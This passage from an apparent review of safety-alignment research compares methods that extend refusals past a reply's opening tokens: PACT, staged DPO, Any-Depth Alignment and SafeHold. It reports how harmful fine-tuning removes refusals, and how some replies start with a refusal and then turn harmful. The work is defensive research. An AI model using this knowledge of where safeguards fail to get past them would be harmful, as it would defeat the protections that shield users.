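| With more weight on the most important ones | 81% | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| With the second prediction | 93% | 94.5% | 89.5% |
| With a smaller share for it later in the reply | 94% | 91% | 86.5% |

Restricting the penalty to 50 tokens helped, but the second prediction helped much more on HarmBench. The improvement therefore depends both on knowing which tokens to protect and on having a reference model that would still refuse at the relevant position.

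Accuracy on the news task was 89.1%, compared with 89.9% after ordinary SFT. PACT also preserved safety well in three other models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it kept at least 99% of replies safe on each of the three sets, while the constraint on early positions kept only 39% safe on StrongREJECT.

These results come mainly from training data with harmful examples. When Wang and colleagues used only harmless news articles, ordinary SFT left the model's safety almost unchanged, and PACT reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 88.6%. That test can't show whether PACT prevents the accidental damage Qi and colleagues found in Llama-2.

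### Staged training and later tokens

A different order of training examples can also make safety training more effective at later positions. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, trained models with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same request. Their method, Staged-Competence, has four steps:

1. The untrained model answers each request. A pair counts as easy if this answer resembles the safe reply more than the unsafe one, and as hard if the reverse is true.
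2. The software sorts all pairs from easy to hard and divides them into three stages.
3. Within each stage, training starts with the easiest pairs and gradually admits harder ones.
4. After each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference model for the next.

DPO measures progress relative to the reference model, so updating the reference in the last step lets each stage build on the previous one. It can also let the model move further from its original state.

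To measure the effect along a reply, Kumar and colleagues took 200 unsafe replies and calculated how much training had reduced the log-probability of each token:

$$\delta(t) = \ln p_{\text{before}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \ln p_{\text{after}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

At positions 20 to 100, the average suppression was 3.3 nats with ordinary DPO and 9.0 nats with Staged-Competence. A 3.3-nat reduction makes a token about 27 times less likely, and a 9.0-nat reduction makes it about 8,100 times less likely.

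Suppression also increased at the opening. Total suppression across all measured positions roughly tripled, while suppression at positions 20 to 100 grew by a factor of 2.7. Staged training therefore seems to have strengthened the effect almost everywhere rather than shifting it towards later tokens. Even ordinary DPO had a clear effect well beyond the opening in this test.

When one unsafe reply becomes less probable, the model could still continue from that point with a differently worded unsafe sentence, or with poor text, instead of refusing. The share of replies that are harmful is a better test. On three sets of requests unlike those in training, it fell from 23.5% with ordinary DPO to 9.9% with Staged-Competence, averaged over three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Scores on two tests of general ability changed by at most about 3 points, and the models refused almost no harmless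 requests.

Kumar and colleagues used versions of the models whose safety training had already been removed, so all safe behaviour had to come from their own training. This makes the comparison cleaner but less like ordinary development. On the original versions, harmful replies were already rare, and the method maintained safety or improved it only slightly. GPT-4o-mini both selected the training pairs and judged the replies, although its judgements matched human ones in 93% of 200 checked cases.

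### Asking the model again in mid-reply

In Any-Depth Alignment, Zhang and colleagues repeat a marker in the middle of a reply to make the model decide again whether to refuse, without changing its weights. Chat software normally places this marker before each reply to signal the start of the model's turn. In safety training, refusals come directly after the marker, so the model associates it with deciding whether to refuse.

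In the first version of the method, the software pauses at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and makes a copy of the text with the marker added. The model continues the copy for up to 20 tokens. If the model starts to refuse, the software stops the original reply and shows the refusal. Otherwise, the software discards the copy and the model continues the original reply.

The second version reads the model's hidden state at the repeated marker and generates no extra text. A probe trained on harmful and harmless replies then determines whether to stop. The check takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the reply is.

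On Gemma-2-9B, after 500 tokens of harmful text, the first version produced a refusal in 79% to 94% of cases, while the probe stopped at least 99.7%. The probe stopped at most 1.8% of harmless replies on each of eight test sets. It also remained more effective after later fine-tuning than recovery training did. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, it still stopped more than 99% of harmful replies 100 tokens in.

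The tests covered several families of open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The first version also raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate above 95% at depths of up to 500 tokens. The probe needs access to hidden states, so only whoever runs the model can use it. A few harmful tokens may also reach the user before either check runs.

### Does the model recognise harm throughout the reply?

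Zhang and colleagues see these results as evidence that a model recognises harm throughout a reply, but that safety training makes it express this recognition only at the start. This is compatible with the measurements by Qi and colleagues, which compare next-token probabilities and don't measure what a model can recognise. But the two readings suggest different remedies. If a model already recognises harm later in a reply, developers may only need to make it act on that recognition.

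The probe's accuracy is weak support by itself. A long harmful reply is easy to recognise from its text, so almost any capable model that reads it should contain the information that it is harmful. The harmful replies in the probe's training data and in the main tests came from a GPT model that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned to be harmful, while the harmless training replies came from other sources, so the probe may have learned some differences in style. But it also stopped nearly all harmful replies that the tested models wrote themselves, which style alone would not easily explain.

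The first version of Any-Depth Alignment is better evidence because the model itself produces the refusal, with its original weights and without a probe. It shows that a well-trained model can still respond to harmful content by refusing when something prompts it to start again. This version worked less well on a DeepSeek reasoning model with weaker safety training, although the probe still detected harm almost perfectly there. Recognising harm is apparently not enough if the model has not learned to refuse.

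Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, found a similar gap in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on harmful examples had removed most of the models' refusals, probes could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. Tian and colleagues trained a new probe for each version of a model, so the result shows that the information was still available but doesn't show that the original safety mechanism had survived.

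They also found that an opening refusal does not always last. After one such fine-tuning, the initial refusal probability was still above 90% for 32 of 110 requests, but 22 of those 32 replies began with a refusal and then became harmful. In the base models that Qi and colleagues tested, a clear refusal at the start had almost always kept the rest of the reply safe. The fine-tuning apparently weakened this effect as well.

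Tian and colleagues therefore propose a remedy, SafeHold, that protects both parts. During fine-tuning, it keeps the predictions for the first token close to the original model's and also trains the model on complete refusals. Using both methods worked better than either alone in all 15 combinations of model and test, and the models refused only 2.73% of harmless requests on average.

Other work fits the distinction between recognising harm and refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B these representations differ most in the late layers. *HARC* also hypothesises that the model continues to recognise harm during the reply, and the results of Any-Depth Alignment support this hypothesis more directly.

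In reasoning models, the decision whether to refuse can come before the reply begins. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) shows through resampling that the chain of reasoning influences whether the model refuses. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in some poorly protected reasoning models, an internal tendency to refuse stays strong for most of the reasoning, then drops sharply in the last few tokens before the reply. Better-protected models, such as Qwen3's thinking models, show little or no such drop.

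Safety training can also use this reasoning. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request and state a decision before it replies. After this training, the model's predictions differed from the untrained model's across the assessment, most of all near the decision and less afterwards. Overwriting the decision still changed how safe the reply was, so there was still a decisive point, but it came later in the text. With the reasoning-based training in *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), the divergence from the base model stayed high throughout replies to safety-related requests and low on general ones. This shows that safety training can change predictions far beyond the opening, although a high divergence could partly reflect a different style of reasoning.
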